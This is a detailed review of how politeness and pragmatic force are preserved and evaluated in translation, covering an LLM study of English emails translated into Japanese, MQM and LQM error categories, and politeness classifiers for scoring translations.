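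Adaptation can also add things that nobody said. The apologetic version of the Friday request, for example, contains an apology that the junior never made. House would reply that a covert translation needn't match the source phrase by phrase, as long as the whole has the same function. That is convincing for a formula such as "I'm sorry to ask when you are busy", which readers treat as part of a polite request, but less so for "I'm sorry for the late notice", which admits a fault, or "I need them for the board", which may be false. A useful test is whether the recipient could later hold the writer to the added words. Even a formula can be wrong in a dispute, where the writer may have decided not to apologise.

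The most serious objection is that the "norm" may be a national stereotype. House discusses critics who consider the idea of a single culture per language outdated, including Adrian Holliday, who proposed studying "small cultures" instead. She agrees that no culture is uniform or free of outside influence, but replies that researchers still describe cultures and that ordinary people notice members of other groups behaving differently. The second reply is weak, because stereotypes are also based on what people think they notice about other groups.

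House's conditions for using the filter are a better defence. They would rule out changing a request because "the Japanese are polite", but allow a change supported by a good collection of comparable emails. House and Kádár also include groups defined by region, class, age, sex and profession, so the relevant norm might be how junior engineers write to their managers. However, House concedes that norms change and research lags behind, and elsewhere describes using the filter as imperfect in principle. Where there is no good research, House's default is to assume that the cultures are compatible and leave the text alone. A translator into Japanese can follow that advice by not adding an apology, but still has to choose a level of politeness for the verb endings.

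Readers can also make allowances if they know that a message is a translation. Nord (1991), in *Scopos, loyalty, and translational conventions*, argues that translators who depart from what readers expect of a translation must say so and explain why, so as not to deceive them. A line such as "Translated automatically from English" would be a start. It may make the colleague more forgiving of an abrupt request, though they still wouldn't know whether the abruptness came from the writer or the software.

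### What to state in advance

House recommends keeping linguistic analysis separate from judgements of quality. An evaluator can record that a translation added an apology and a humble verb before deciding whether that was good. This lets evaluators agree on what the translation changed even if they disagree about whether it should keep the source's effect or follow the target's norms.

Scoring meaning and fit separately can reveal problems that a single score would hide. Merx and colleagues had native speakers of five languages score translations once for how well they preserved the meaning and once for how well they fit the instruction. The two scores usually agreed, but they differed by more than 20 points out of 100 for 12% of all items and 21% of those from conversations. One Khmer translation got 100 for meaning and 50 for fit, with the comment "Perfect translation, but the tone is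 too harsh".

Before anyone sees the translations, the evaluator should write down the text type, the relationship, the purpose and the standard. For the Friday request, the entry might read:

- **Text type:** a work email, which should read as if someone had written it in Japanese.
- **Relationship:** a junior employee writing to a senior colleague they know fairly well.
- **Purpose:** to get the figures by Friday and stay on good terms.
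- **Standard:** as close to the Japanese norm as the source is to the English one, judged against emails from juniors to seniors in Japanese offices. The translation may add polite formulas but no new facts, promises or admissions of fault.

For the manager's angry message, the relationship would be different and the purpose would be "to get the figures and show that patience is running out". The pleasant reminder would then fail, no matter how natural its Japanese was.

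## A test on English emails translated into Japanese

*Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity* describes a test, similar to the Friday request, that Helene Tenzer, Oumnia Abidi and Stefan Feuerriegel ran in 2025. They had OpenAI's GPT-4.5 translate emails from an American employee to a supervisor into Japanese. They coded the wording with House and Kádár's categories, then asked Japanese readers whether the tone was appropriate. Telling the model who was writing to whom changed the wording considerably and raised the readers' ratings slightly.

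Tenzer and colleagues want a translation to reproduce the original's intended social effect, but they measure success by Japanese norms. The two standards mostly agree for ordinary emails, but they can conflict when a translation adds something the writer didn't say, which happened at least once in this study.

### Five emails and three prompts

Employees of a large technology company, all native speakers of American English, wrote the five emails. The contents are fictional, but the employees wrote as they naturally would at work. One email asks for a deadline extension, one declines a work event outside office hours, one disagrees with an unrealistic timeline, one apologises for sending incorrect data, and one thanks the supervisor for approving a proposal.

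The emails are longer than the Friday request. In the first, the writer asks for two more days on a report because the dashboard that supplies its data is out of date. The dashboard's owner has promised to update it within 24 hours, they explain. They apologise for any inconvenience and say they will learn the update schedule so that they can plan future reports around it. The email opens with the supervisor's first name and ends with the writer's.

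GPT-4.5 translated each email with three different prompts:

- **Plain:** "Please translate the following email to Japanese."
- **Audience-targeted:** The model is to act as an experienced translator who knows Japanese business etiquette. The prompt explains that a US subordinate is writing to a Japanese supervisor, and asks for a polite, respectful tone that sounds natural in a professional setting.
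- **Instructional:** This adds a paragraph of advice to the audience-targeted prompt. Writers address superiors by surname and title, open and close with stock phrases, use honorifics and often sign with their full name. They avoid direct refusals, show humility, and apologise more when they impose on someone senior.

Three experts in prompt writing and two native speakers with expertise in Japanese business communication checked the prompts. Tenzer and colleagues set the model's "temperature", which controls how random its word choices are, to zero. This makes the output more repeatable, but it also left them with only one translation for each email and prompt. If one of the 15 translations happened to contain an unusual phrase, it would look like an effect of the prompt.

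### How the coders worked

Tenzer trained Saki Sugimoto, a native Japanese speaker, to use the coding scheme, and they practised on an email from outside the study. The two then coded the five English emails separately and compared their work line by line until they agreed. Sugimoto coded the 15 translations alone. When a phrase seemed to her peculiar to Japanese, she and Tenzer checked it against the research literature, and they added a few codes for such phrases.

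The procedure follows House and Kádár's advice to combine an insider's view with an outsider's. But only one person coded the Japanese, so we cannot tell how often a second coder would have disagreed. Most of the counts are so small that one or two disputed phrases could change the pattern.

These are the main results. Some rows add several codes together:

| Feature | English | Plain | Audience-targeted | Instructional |
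|---|---|---|---|---|
| First names | 10 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Surnames | 0 | 0 | 12 | 11 |
| Honorific suffixes | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Job titles | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Wordings that put the writer, the reader or people in general in view | 34 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Direct statements of intention or want | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Questions about a condition, such as ability | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Hints | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| All downgraders | 12 | 9 | 5 | 13 |
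| Self-deprecation (one of the downgraders) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| All upgraders | 7 | 7 | 15 | 13 |
| All supportive moves | 15 | 16 | 14 | 12 |
| Apology-prefaces (one of the supportive moves) | 0 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Attempts to get a commitment in advance (another supportive move) | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

### Where the counts support the summary

Tenzer and colleagues expected the translations to move closer to Japanese habits with each more detailed prompt. They conclude that four of their six categories show this stepwise shift: forms of address, perspective, upgraders and supportive moves. Their counts clearly support this only for forms of address.

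With the plain prompt, the model kept the first names and added the general suffix *-san* or *-sama*. With the audience-targeted prompt, it used surnames for both people. With the instructional prompt, it also used job titles and gave the writer's full name. The English emails contain only first names, so any surname in the Japanese must be a placeholder or a guess. Someone using these prompts at work would have to supply the surnames or correct them afterwards.

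The plain prompt produced nearly all the change in perspective. The English emails contain 34 wordings that refer to the writer, the reader, both or people in general, and the plain Japanese versions contain none. Japanese writers normally leave out the pronouns that English uses for this, and GPT-4.5 evidently left them out without needing an instruction. The two longer prompts each brought back one reference to the writer, in the apology email. Tenzer and colleagues see this as a further gain in sensitivity, because a Japanese writer may refer to themselves in an apology to accept full responsibility. That may be right, but the evidence is one instance per prompt.

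The number of upgraders is seven in both the English and the plain Japanese, rises to 15 with the audience-targeted prompt and falls to 13 with the instructional one, so the paper is wrong to say that they increase "steadily". Most are intensifiers that strengthen thanks or apologies. One example is *kongo tomo* ("from now on as well"), which extends the writer's gratitude into the future. Here the upgraders make the emails more deferential rather than harsher.

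The number of supportive moves barely changed, but their type did. The English writers sometimes thanked the supervisor for agreeing before the supervisor had done so, which the coders counted as trying to get a commitment in advance. The plain translations kept some of these attempts, and the other versions dropped them all. In their place, the model sometimes put an apology before the difficult part, which Tenzer and colleagues call an apology-preface. For example, the audience-targeted version of the disagreement includes *Otesū o okake itashimasu ga*, which they render as "[I] will humbly impose trouble on you, but …". The English request for an extension also contains an apology, but it comes after the request. Apology-prefaces don't become more common with each prompt, since the plain versions have two, as many as the instructional ones.

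The downgrader counts suggest that totals are a poor measure of politeness. The audience-targeted translations have five, fewer than the plain translations or the English, yet readers preferred them to the plain ones. Tenzer and colleagues point to changes in the type of downgrader rather than a steady rise in number. The English writers softened their messages with phrases such as "I believe", while the Japanese versions use honorific verb forms. For example, the instructional version of the disagreement email uses *Go-kentō itadakenai deshō ka* ("Could I humbly receive your consideration?").

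Directness hardly changed. The instructional prompt describes Japanese communication as often indirect, but all five directness codes for its translations are for direct wordings. The polite question just quoted seems to belong among the questions about a condition, yet the table has none for this prompt. Perhaps the coders counted the disagreement as the head act of that email and the question as part of what softened it.

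This test is too limited to show that GPT-4.5 can't be indirect in Japanese. Each set of five emails has only four to six directness codes, and two of the emails are an apology and a thank-you, which fit poorly on a scale designed for requests. A Japanese writer can also make a direct request more deferential by changing the verb, which doesn't change its place on the scale.

### An admission that the writer did not make

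The most worrying addition is in the request for an extension, where GPT-4.5, given the instructional prompt, inserted *watashi no kakunin-busoku*, "my failure to check properly". In the English email, the writer explains the delay by saying that the dashboard is out of date, and never mentions failing to check anything.

The coders recorded this as self-deprecation, a downgrader specific to Japanese. Tenzer and colleagues explain that it draws attention to the writer's shortcomings so that the supervisor will accept the request more easily. A Japanese employee might well write such a phrase, and the supervisor might read it as ordinary modesty. The phrase also has some basis in the English email, where the writer promises to get a better understanding of the update schedule.

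But the phrase names a particular mistake, unlike a general apology for causing trouble. If the supervisor later asks why the report was late, the employee will appear to have admitted fault in writing, in a language they may not be able to read. This translation would fail the standard suggested earlier for the Friday request, which rules out new admissions of fault. The coding counts the phrase only as one more Japanese feature.

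An evaluator could prevent this by recording changes in content as well as politeness. The prompt could also forbid adding facts or admissions. The instructional prompt instead called for phrases that convey humility wherever suitable, and the study didn't test a version with such a restriction.

### What Japanese readers thought

For the second part of the study, Tenzer and colleagues recruited 50 native speakers of Japanese through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Their average age was 44, and 41 of them were women. The participants read all 15 translations in random order, except that two versions of the same email never appeared in a row. They didn't see the English emails. The researchers had registered their analysis plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick a favourable analysis after seeing the data.

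Each person answered eight questions about each email on a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree"). Three asked whether its levels of politeness, directness and formality were appropriate and effective. The other five asked about complying with it, for example whether the reader would follow its suggestion if possible. The averages were:

| | Plain | Audience-targeted | Instructional |
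|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriateness | 5.52 | 5.72 | 5.83 |
| Intention to comply | 5.41 | 5.55 | 5.64 |

Both longer prompts did significantly better than the plain one on appropriateness, meaning that differences this large would be unlikely if the choice of prompt had no effect. The two longer prompts did not differ significantly from each other. On intention to comply, only the instructional and plain prompts differed significantly. A second analysis, which accounted for some readers rating more generously and some emails being more popular, gave the same pattern.

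The improvements are small. The largest, 0.31 points for appropriateness, is about a twentieth of the scale's range. Each reader answered three questions about appropriateness per email, so this gain is roughly equal to raising one of the three answers by one point. The gain for compliance, 0.23 points, is roughly equal to raising one of five answers by one point.

The study could detect such small differences because every reader rated every version, so generous and strict readers affected all three averages equally. Once differences in readers' overall generosity are removed, the choice of prompt accounts for about 16% of the remaining variation in their average appropriateness scores and 11% for compliance. The true gains could be somewhat smaller or larger than those measured. For example, the 95% confidence interval for the instructional prompt's gain in appropriateness over the plain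 one runs from 0.10 to 0.52.

Tenzer and colleagues also write that judgements clustered more tightly as the prompts became more detailed, which they take as a sign of growing consensus. Their figures don't support this. The standard deviation of the appropriateness scores, which measures their spread around the average, was 0.83 for the plain prompt, 0.91 for the audience-targeted one and 0.84 for the instructional one.

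### How good the plain translations were

The plain translations scored about one and a half points above the midpoint of the scale, even though they addressed the supervisor by first name. The typical reader therefore seems to have found them acceptable, which is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the paper's warning that default LLM output is often too direct, casual or impolite. A few readers may still have found particular emails rude, and one rude email can matter a great deal at work.

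The study has no human translations for comparison, so it is hard to say how much better the machine translations could have been. If a professional's versions had scored 5.9, the instructional prompt would have closed most of the gap, but if they had scored 6.7, only about a quarter of it. Emails written in Japanese by Japanese employees would also have been a useful benchmark, showing whether real juniors apologise and belittle themselves as much as the instructional prompt suggests.

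The readers also saw three versions of the same email, whereas a real supervisor receives only one. Readers who can compare versions may notice that one has more polite set phrases and rate it higher for the effort, which probably makes the differences between prompts look larger than they would be in practice. The researchers selected readers by their first language and their record on Prolific, not by management experience. The paper gives two wordings of the question about politeness, and only one asks readers to answer as a supervisor.

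The questions about compliance suit some emails better than others. A supervisor can grant an extension or revise a timeline, but it isn't clear what complying with a thank-you email would involve. The answers also record only intentions, and Tenzer and colleagues acknowledge that finding out what recipients actually do would require a field experiment.

Because the readers didn't see the English, their ratings don't measure whether the translations were faithful. A reader would have no reason to object to "my failure to check properly", and might even like the employee better for it. Some of the instructional prompt's advantage could therefore have come from additions that the writer would have rejected.

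### What the averages hide

The appropriateness score combines the answers about politeness, directness and formality. Tenzer and colleagues justify this by the consistency of the answers, which they measure with a statistic called Cronbach's alpha. It was 0.970, where 1 is the maximum. But they calculated it across all 45 answers from each person (three questions for each of 15 emails), and alpha tends to be high when there are many answers. If r is the average correlation between answers, a standard form of the statistic is

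α = 45r / (1 + 44r)

An r of only 0.42 is enough to give an alpha of 0.97, so readers' views of directness could have differed noticeably from their views of politeness. Separate averages would have been especially useful because the coders found so little change in directness. If readers had still found the directness more appropriate in the instructional versions, this would suggest the coding missed something they noticed.

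The averages also combine all five emails. The extra instructions may have helped a lot with the refusal and not at all with the thanks, or even made one email worse. Even separate averages couldn't show whether a difference came from the speech act or the particular email, because there was only one email for each speech act.

### Which part of the prompt helped

Tenzer and colleagues conclude that users can get noticeably better translations by adding one simple line of cultural context. But the audience-targeted prompt they tested is six sentences long. It contains a role for the model, the recipient's country, the difference in rank and an explicit request for politeness. Any of these could have caused the improvement, and perhaps "Make it polite" would have worked just as well.

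One way to find out would be to add the pieces one at a time. Reversing the ranks would also help, since all five emails go from a junior to a senior and a model could do well by always being deferential. The researchers suggest that translation tools offer a "culture-aware" switch or a "Japanese workplace" profile, but a setting that contains only the country would still leave the model to guess who outranks whom.

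The coding is partly circular, because the instructional prompt recommends titles, full names, humility and apologies, and the coders then counted titles, names, self-deprecation and apologies. The four job titles mainly show that GPT-4.5 followed its instructions. The surnames in the audience-targeted versions are better evidence of the model's prior knowledge, because that prompt has no advice about names. The readers' ratings don't have this problem and show a much smaller gain from the extra advice.

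*Prompting for Pragmatics* (2026), a later version of the study, appeared in *Management International Review* in August. Its abstract describes a "threshold effect" in which both longer prompts significantly outperform the plain one, but the instructional prompt does not score significantly higher than the audience-targeted one. It is unclear from the abstract whether both longer prompts outperform the plain one on both measures. In the 2025 version, the audience-targeted prompt's gain in intention to comply was not significant.

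"Threshold" may also be too strong a word for the second part. In the 2025 figures, the extra advice raised appropriateness by 0.11 points, with a standard error of 0.07 and a 95% interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.25 before correcting for multiple comparisons. The true gain could be zero or as large as the 0.20 points gained by moving from the plain prompt to the audience-targeted one. These results therefore can't establish that the benefit levels off, though a study with more emails could settle the question.

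Detailed prompts don't always help. In *How well do Large Language Models handle Machine Translation?*, 132 native speakers of Czech rated the naturalness and grammar of marketing and literary passages translated from Spanish by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3. Translations from simple prompts scored reliably higher than those from detailed ones. The two results are compatible because a prompt can state the writer's relationship to a supervisor, which the model would otherwise have to infer from the email, whereas advice about grammar may add little when the model already writes grammatical Czech.

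Tenzer and colleagues expect their results to hold for other models, because earlier research found that many LLMs perform similarly. That is a weak basis for predicting small differences in tone, and OpenAI has since replaced GPT-4.5 with more capable models. These may write better Japanese emails from a plain prompt, so longer prompts might improve them less. The researchers also translated only into Japanese, which is well represented in training data. They suspect that a short description of the recipient would help less with languages that have little training data, because the model may not have learned the conventions it should follow.

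Repeating the whole study on a new model would be slow. Coding the 20 emails took about 50 hours, which the researchers give as their reason for using so few.

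## Error categories for human annotators

Tenzer and Sugimoto's codes describe the wording of a translation but don't mark errors. Companies that buy translations and organizers of contests such as WMT usually want to know what is wrong and how serious each error is. Many of them use Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), the error-marking scheme used to produce some of COMET's training data. Annotators can record a rude translation in MQM, but such errors fall under so many categories that they are hard to count.

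### How MQM produces a score

Suppose a system translates the Friday request for a senior colleague with *okutte kurenai?*, the wording for a friend. An annotator highlights those words (the "span"), chooses a category, such as "register", and assigns a severity. Lommel, Gladkoff and colleagues (2024), in *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement*, describe the usual four levels:

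| Severity | Meaning | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | A matter of preference, or not the translator's fault | 0 |
| Minor | Limited effect on the text's usefulness for its purpose | 1 |
| Major | Seriously affects how well readers can understand, trust or use the text, or appears in a prominent place | 5 |
| Critical | Makes the whole text unfit for its purpose, or risks serious harm, including to someone's reputation | 25 |

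The basic score is then

100 × (1 − total penalty ÷ number of words)

An organisation can also weight each category, for instance to make accuracy count for more in legal texts and style for more in marketing. It then sets a pass mark. In one of Lommel and colleagues' examples, a text passes with up to 10 penalty points per 1,000 words, which allows ten minor errors or two major ones.

Lommel and colleagues consider scores for single sentences meaningless, because even trained linguists disagree about where an error begins and ends, what type it is and how serious it is. They set the minimum sample size at about 250 words. Few work emails are that long, so an evaluator would have to pool many of them to compare two systems.

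### Where a rude translation is filed

Lommel, Burchardt and colleagues (2018), in *Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) Issue Types*, define over 100 types of error. None is specifically for a change of illocutionary force, so an annotator has to pick the nearest type. Here is where some of the failures discussed so far might go:

| Translation | What goes wrong | Likely type |
|---|---|---|
| *Okutte kurenai?* to a superior | The verb form suits a friend | Grammatical register |
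| A pleasant reminder in place of the manager's angry message | The reader doesn't learn that the manager is losing patience | Register or mistranslation |
| "Help me open the window" | An ordinary Chinese request becomes an order | Overly literal |
| "Are you able to send me the figures?" | An ordinary request sounds like a doubt about competence | Unidiomatic |
| The request without "I know you're busy with the audit" | The softening is gone | Omission |
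| "My failure to check properly" | The writer never admitted this | Addition |

The 2018 document classifies even its two error types for formality inconsistently. "Register" covers general formality, and "grammatical register" covers choices such as German *du* or *Sie*. The overview lists "register" under style and "grammatical register" under fluency, but their individual entries list them under fluency and accuracy, respectively.

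Organisations choose their own subset of the error types, and some leave out formality. Silva, Buchicchio and colleagues (2024) tested an earlier scheme for translation into Chinese that had no register category. In *Data-driven Asian Adapted MQM Typology and Automation in Translation Quality Workflows*, they call the category essential for Chinese, Japanese and Korean.

### Splitting up "mistranslation"

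A study of Arabic shows how much a broad error category can hide. Arabic speakers mostly write formal texts in Modern Standard Arabic but talk in regional dialects, so a translation can be correct Arabic and still sound wrong in a conversation. *LQM* (Magdy, Alwajih and colleagues, 2026) uses 3,850 sentences from transcribed TV dialogue, 550 in each of seven dialects: Egyptian, Emirati, Jordanian, Mauritanian, Moroccan, Palestinian and Yemeni. Six LLMs translated all seven dialects into English, and English into five of them. In a sample of the output, annotators marked 6,113 error spans in 3,495 translations.

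Annotators using MQM's categories labelled 60.09% of the errors "mistranslation" and only 0.51% "language register". They reported using "mistranslation" for very different problems, including requests with the wrong force, mishandled honorifics, the wrong dialect and proverbs translated word for word.

LQM, short for Linguistically Motivated Multidimensional Quality Metrics, sorts errors into six levels instead. Four of them cover meaning (semantics), grammar (morphosyntax), spelling and punctuation (orthography), and garbled characters (graphetics). The other two are the ones that matter most for pragmatics:

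| Level | Subcategory | What goes wrong | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sociolinguistics | Standardization interference | Standard Arabic replaces the dialect | 904 |
| Sociolinguistics | Wrong dialect | Features of another dialect appear | 539 |
| Sociolinguistics | Register mismatch | The text is too formal or too informal | 31 |
| Pragmatics | Proverbs and other fixed expressions | The figurative meaning is lost | 289 |
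| Pragmatics | Speech acts | The illocutionary force changes | 104 |
| Pragmatics | Forms of address | A title, honorific or call to someone goes wrong | 97 |
| Pragmatics | Discourse markers | A linking or emphasising word is misread | 35 |
| Pragmatics | Code switching | Words from another language are mishandled | 19 |

In one error with a form of address, the system translates "Dad, I prefer it for the sake of hygiene" as "I'm his father, it's better for hygiene."

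The 3,673 errors previously labeled "mistranslation" became 1,443 sociolinguistic errors, 544 pragmatic errors and 1,686 semantic errors, such as wrong names and unknown dialect words. The number of register errors stayed at 31. The subcategories closest to politeness are speech acts, forms of address and register mismatch. Together they have 232 errors, or 3.8% of the total, and an evaluator who relied on MQM's register label would have found 31 of them.

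The LQM counts add up so exactly to the MQM counts that Magdy and colleagues seem to have sorted the same spans into finer categories. For example, the 453 additions under MQM became 263 additions and 190 hallucinations under LQM. The comparison therefore shows which kinds of error a single MQM label had combined, but not whether annotators who used LQM from the start would notice more pragmatic errors.

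The types of error differed greatly with the direction of translation. Speech-act errors were 2.5% of all errors in translations into English and 0.5% in translations into the dialects, where 57% of the errors were the use of Standard Arabic or the wrong dialect. Pragmatic errors of all kinds made up 24.3% of the errors in translations from Egyptian but 3.4% in those from Mauritanian. That gap may be due as much to the annotators as to the models, since the paper's appendix says the two linguists who annotated the English translations were native speakers of Egyptian Arabic. They had a Standard Arabic version of each sentence to help them, but a changed tone is probably easier to notice in one's own dialect.

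### How far annotators agree

Two people annotated 377 of the items in the Arabic study and usually found problems in the same places. On a scale from 0 to 1, their agreement was 0.82 when overlapping spans counted as a match and 0.44 when the spans had to be identical.

For overlapping spans, Magdy and colleagues also report Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa was 0.68 for the broad category and 0.43 for severity. Agreement on the exact error type, not corrected for chance, was 0.48. These figures combine all errors, so they don't show how well annotators agree about speech acts or forms of address. Two outside linguists who reviewed LQM thought the boundaries between its semantic, pragmatic and sociolinguistic categories needed clarifying, and the team revised the definitions.

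Tailoring error categories to a language doesn't always improve agreement between annotators. Silva and colleagues designed a version of MQM for East Asian languages, adding error types for features such as Japanese particles. For Japanese, the average kappa was 0.53, compared with 0.63 for the general scheme, which the annotators already knew. The test was small, with about 1,100 words of Japanese and two annotators, one of them not a native speaker.

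### The severity of a wrong honorific

LQM scores each translation with MQM's usual penalties, but does not let the result fall below zero:

score = max(0, 100 × (1 − sum of severities ÷ length in words))

For a 20-word sentence with a single error, this gives:

| Error | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 100 × (1 − 1/20) | 95 |
| Major | 100 × (1 − 5/20) | 75 |
| Critical | 100 × (1 − 25/20) = −25, raised to 0 | 0 |

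The result depends heavily on the penalty for a critical error. Silva and colleagues use 10 instead of 25, which would give this sentence 50.

One critical error brings the score of any sentence of up to 25 words down to the floor of zero, and further errors can't lower it. Command R7B, the weakest model overall, averaged 35.9 for translation from English into Egyptian when Magdy and colleagues scored each sentence separately, but got 9.9 when they added up all the penalties and all the words before dividing. The floor probably explains much of the difference, because it stops very bad sentences from cancelling out good ones.

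The severity of *okutte kurenai?* depends on the email's purpose. If the purpose is only to convey information, an annotator would call the error minor, because the superior can tell which figures to send and when. If it includes staying on good terms, the error seriously affects that purpose, and "major" fits better. "Critical" seems right only where the offence could do lasting damage, as in a first email to an important client. For a request to a superior, "major" is probably the best default, with "minor" for a form that is polite but not quite humble enough. Annotators need to know the relationship and the purpose to apply this rule. Without that information, they could deduct 5, 25 or 100 points from a 20-word sentence for the same verb ending.

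Repeated errors make scoring harder. Suppose a system uses casual endings throughout an email of ten sentences and 200 words. Ten major errors give a score of 75. *What is MQM*, a help page from the translation company Smartling, describes a variant in which repeated errors are neutral by default, so only the first would count and the score would be 97.5. Since the ten errors come from a single bad choice about how to address the reader, who still encounters it in every sentence, it seems best to mark it once for the whole email, at a severity that reflects the overall impression.

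### "Unnatural style" in Japanese–English dialogue

*MQM-Chat* (Li, Suzuki and colleagues, 2024) adapts MQM to conversation and reduces it to seven error types, none of them for register. Four are general: mistranslation, omission or addition, terminology, and unnatural style (wording that is grammatical but unnatural in the target language). The other three cover problems common in chats: ambiguities and typos in the source, slang and loanwords, and inconsistency between turns, such as a "she" that becomes "you".

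Li and colleagues had annotators mark some Chinese–English and Japanese–English translations with both MQM and MQM-Chat. Between 25% and 87% of the errors marked under MQM received a different type under MQM-Chat, depending on the system, language and chat length. Annotators assigned between 5% and 36% of them to the three chat types.

In *Prompt-Based Interventions and Evaluation Challenges in Culturally Aware Dialogue Translation* (2026), Fong and Hayashi used MQM-Chat to look for cultural problems. They had Llama-3.1-8B, a small LLM, translate casual and business dialogues between Japanese and English. In the basic prompt, they asked only for a translation. In others, they asked for coherence across the dialogue, stated that it was casual or business talk, or asked for a translation suited to Japanese or North American culture. They scored every line with COMET and then examined by hand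 the dialogues with the highest and lowest average scores.

Even in the high-COMET dialogues, only about half the lines were free of errors, compared with 23% in the low-COMET ones. "Unnatural style" made up about 41% of all errors, and nearly half of the errors in translations into Japanese. The three chat error types together made up less than 5% of all errors. The longer prompts sometimes changed the number of errors but hardly changed the share of each type.

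"Unnatural style" had become a catch-all, much as "mistranslation" had for Arabic. It included both overly literal sentences and monotonous replies, in which the system translated *hai*, *ee*, *sō desu ne* and *naruhodo* all as "yeah", although they acknowledge a speaker in different ways. Fong and Hayashi would like MQM-Chat to separate the two. They suggest that standard MQM would class the overly literal sentences as violations of "locale convention", but the 2018 definitions reserve that category for matters like number and address formats, and put "overly literal" under mistranslation. Annotators in a hurry will also differ over how to class these sentences, since even researchers who study the scheme can.

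Three of their examples also show what kind of translation COMET scores highly. In the first, a speaker says they were born in Japan but lived abroad because of their father's job. The basic prompt produced the reply "Wow, where did you go?", which scored 0.948. The prompt with all the extra information produced "Wow, where did you move to?", which fits the conversation better but scored 0.847. The human reference was "Oh, where did you go?", so the first version probably scored higher because it was closer to the reference.

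In the second example, COMET scored the more deferential translation, "Yes, I believe I do", at 0.921 and "Yes, I do" at 0.830. The reference was "Yes I believe so". The metric evidently has no general bias against tactful wording. In the third example, a speaker uses *onsha*, a respectful word for the listener's company. The version with the correct "your company" scored 0.910, while three versions with "our company" scored between 0.909 and 0.915.

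These examples show that COMET can miss such differences, but not how often it does. The error counts also warrant caution. Llama-3.1-8B was a small model even in 2024, and a stronger model would be less likely to confuse "your company" with "our company". Fong and Hayashi examined only dialogues at the two extremes, and they do not report agreement between annotators. They recommend that future studies use several annotators, which matters most for "unnatural style" because a sentence that one person finds unnatural may be acceptable to another.

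### Whether a departure is an error

Fine categories help developers see what to fix, such as a system's habit of slipping into Standard Arabic, which a total of 3,673 mistranslations wouldn't reveal. But annotators can't use these categories to determine whether a departure from the source is a mistake.

An annotator who compares the translation with the source could mark the apology in the apologetic version of the Friday request as an addition, while one who knows Japanese office emails could find nothing wrong with it. The 2018 definition of register doesn't settle such disagreements either. It covers text that is more or less formal than "required by the specifications or general language conventions", so someone still has to supply the specifications or establish the conventions.

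Sometimes the decision is built into a scheme and easy to miss. MQM-Chat treats typos as part of the speaker's style, so a translator should reproduce them. Li and colleagues suggest translating a typo in a Chinese chat as "theere". That may be right for friends, but the junior employee would surely prefer the system to correct a typo in an email to a superior. Fong and Hayashi faced a similar problem when Llama split long turns into several short ones. They classify this as an adaptation rather than an error because they thought it often made the dialogue more natural, but when Llama split turns, it also frequently introduced information from later turns too early.

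*MQM Terminology*, from W3C, the web standards organisation that hosts the MQM group, defines an "issue" as a potential error that a human evaluator hasn't yet confirmed or rejected. The term mainly refers to problems that software has flagged, but annotators could also use it for doubtful politeness choices. They could mark the added apology as an issue, give it the neutral severity so that it carries no penalty, and leave the decision to someone who has the translation brief and a collection of comparable Japanese emails.

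## Measuring politeness with classifiers trained on each language

Human annotators are slow and often disagree about tone, so researchers can instead train a model to predict how polite native speakers would find a text, then use it to score thousands of translations. Havaldar, Stein and colleagues (2025) did this for English, Spanish, Japanese and Chinese in *Towards Style Alignment in Cross-Cultural Translation*. They found that the politeness of a translation only loosely followed that of its source, especially in Japanese. This result looks fairly solid, but their claim that translations drift towards neutral politeness seems to rest partly on an uneven comparison.

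### How the score works

Havaldar, Pressimone and colleagues (2023) collected the ratings for an earlier paper, *Comparing Styles across Languages*. They took 5,700 snippets per language from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss changes to articles. Three native speakers rated each snippet on a five-point scale from "rude" to "polite", and the average became its label. On the scale used in 2025, 0 is rude, 0.5 neutral and 1 polite.

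For each language, the 2025 team trained a separate copy of Mistral-7B, a small LLM, to predict these labels. Such models are often called classifiers, although the ones used here output a number rather than a category. Training them separately lets the Japanese model learn Japanese conventions without interference from English.

Suppose a system translates from English into Japanese. The English model C₁ scores each source text x, and the Japanese model C₂ scores its translation T(x). Ideally, the two scores would be equal for every text:

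C₁(x) = C₂(T(x))

In one of the paper's examples, "After class today, I chatted with Eric, my professor" has a politeness score of 0.631 in English. Its literal Japanese translation scores only 0.142, because Japanese speakers don't normally call a professor by their first name.

To summarise a whole set of source texts X, Havaldar and colleagues use the style-alignment score:

A = r(C₁(X), C₂(T(X)))

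Here r is the Pearson correlation, which is 1 if the translations' scores rise in a straight line with the sources' scores and 0 if there is no linear relationship. The team also calculated A for intimacy, using social media posts in six languages, and for formality, using Yahoo Answers posts in four languages.

### Results by system and language

These are the averages over all three styles and all language pairs:

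| System | Average A |
|---|---|
| Google Translate | 0.58 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.2 (11B) | 0.48 |
| NLLB-1.3B | 0.45 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.37 |

Google Translate's lead comes mostly from intimacy and formality. For politeness alone it averaged about 0.55, and GPT-4 averaged 0.53.

All of these systems are now old, so the 2025 scores are weak evidence of how well current systems handle politeness. Slator's *Google Translate Gets Major Gemini Boost* reports that Google switched Translate to its Gemini models on 12 December 2025, starting with users in the US and India and with translation between English and nearly 20 languages, including Japanese. *Get more context and understand translations more deeply* (Sheets, 2026) describes a feature, added in February 2026, that suggests alternative translations and explains when to use each.

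Havaldar and colleagues conclude that systems do worst when translating into "non-Western" languages, which they take to include Japanese, Chinese and Brazilian Portuguese. For politeness, this is clearly true only of Japanese. GPT-4 averaged 0.39 into Japanese, but its 0.55 into Chinese nearly matched its 0.56 into Spanish. Chinese did worst on intimacy, at 0.28. GPT-4's formality score was higher into Portuguese (0.50) than into English (0.46), which doesn't fit the pattern.

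It is also hard to say how good 0.58 is. Both scoring models make mistakes, so even a perfect translator would get less than 1, and the study didn't score any human translations for comparison.

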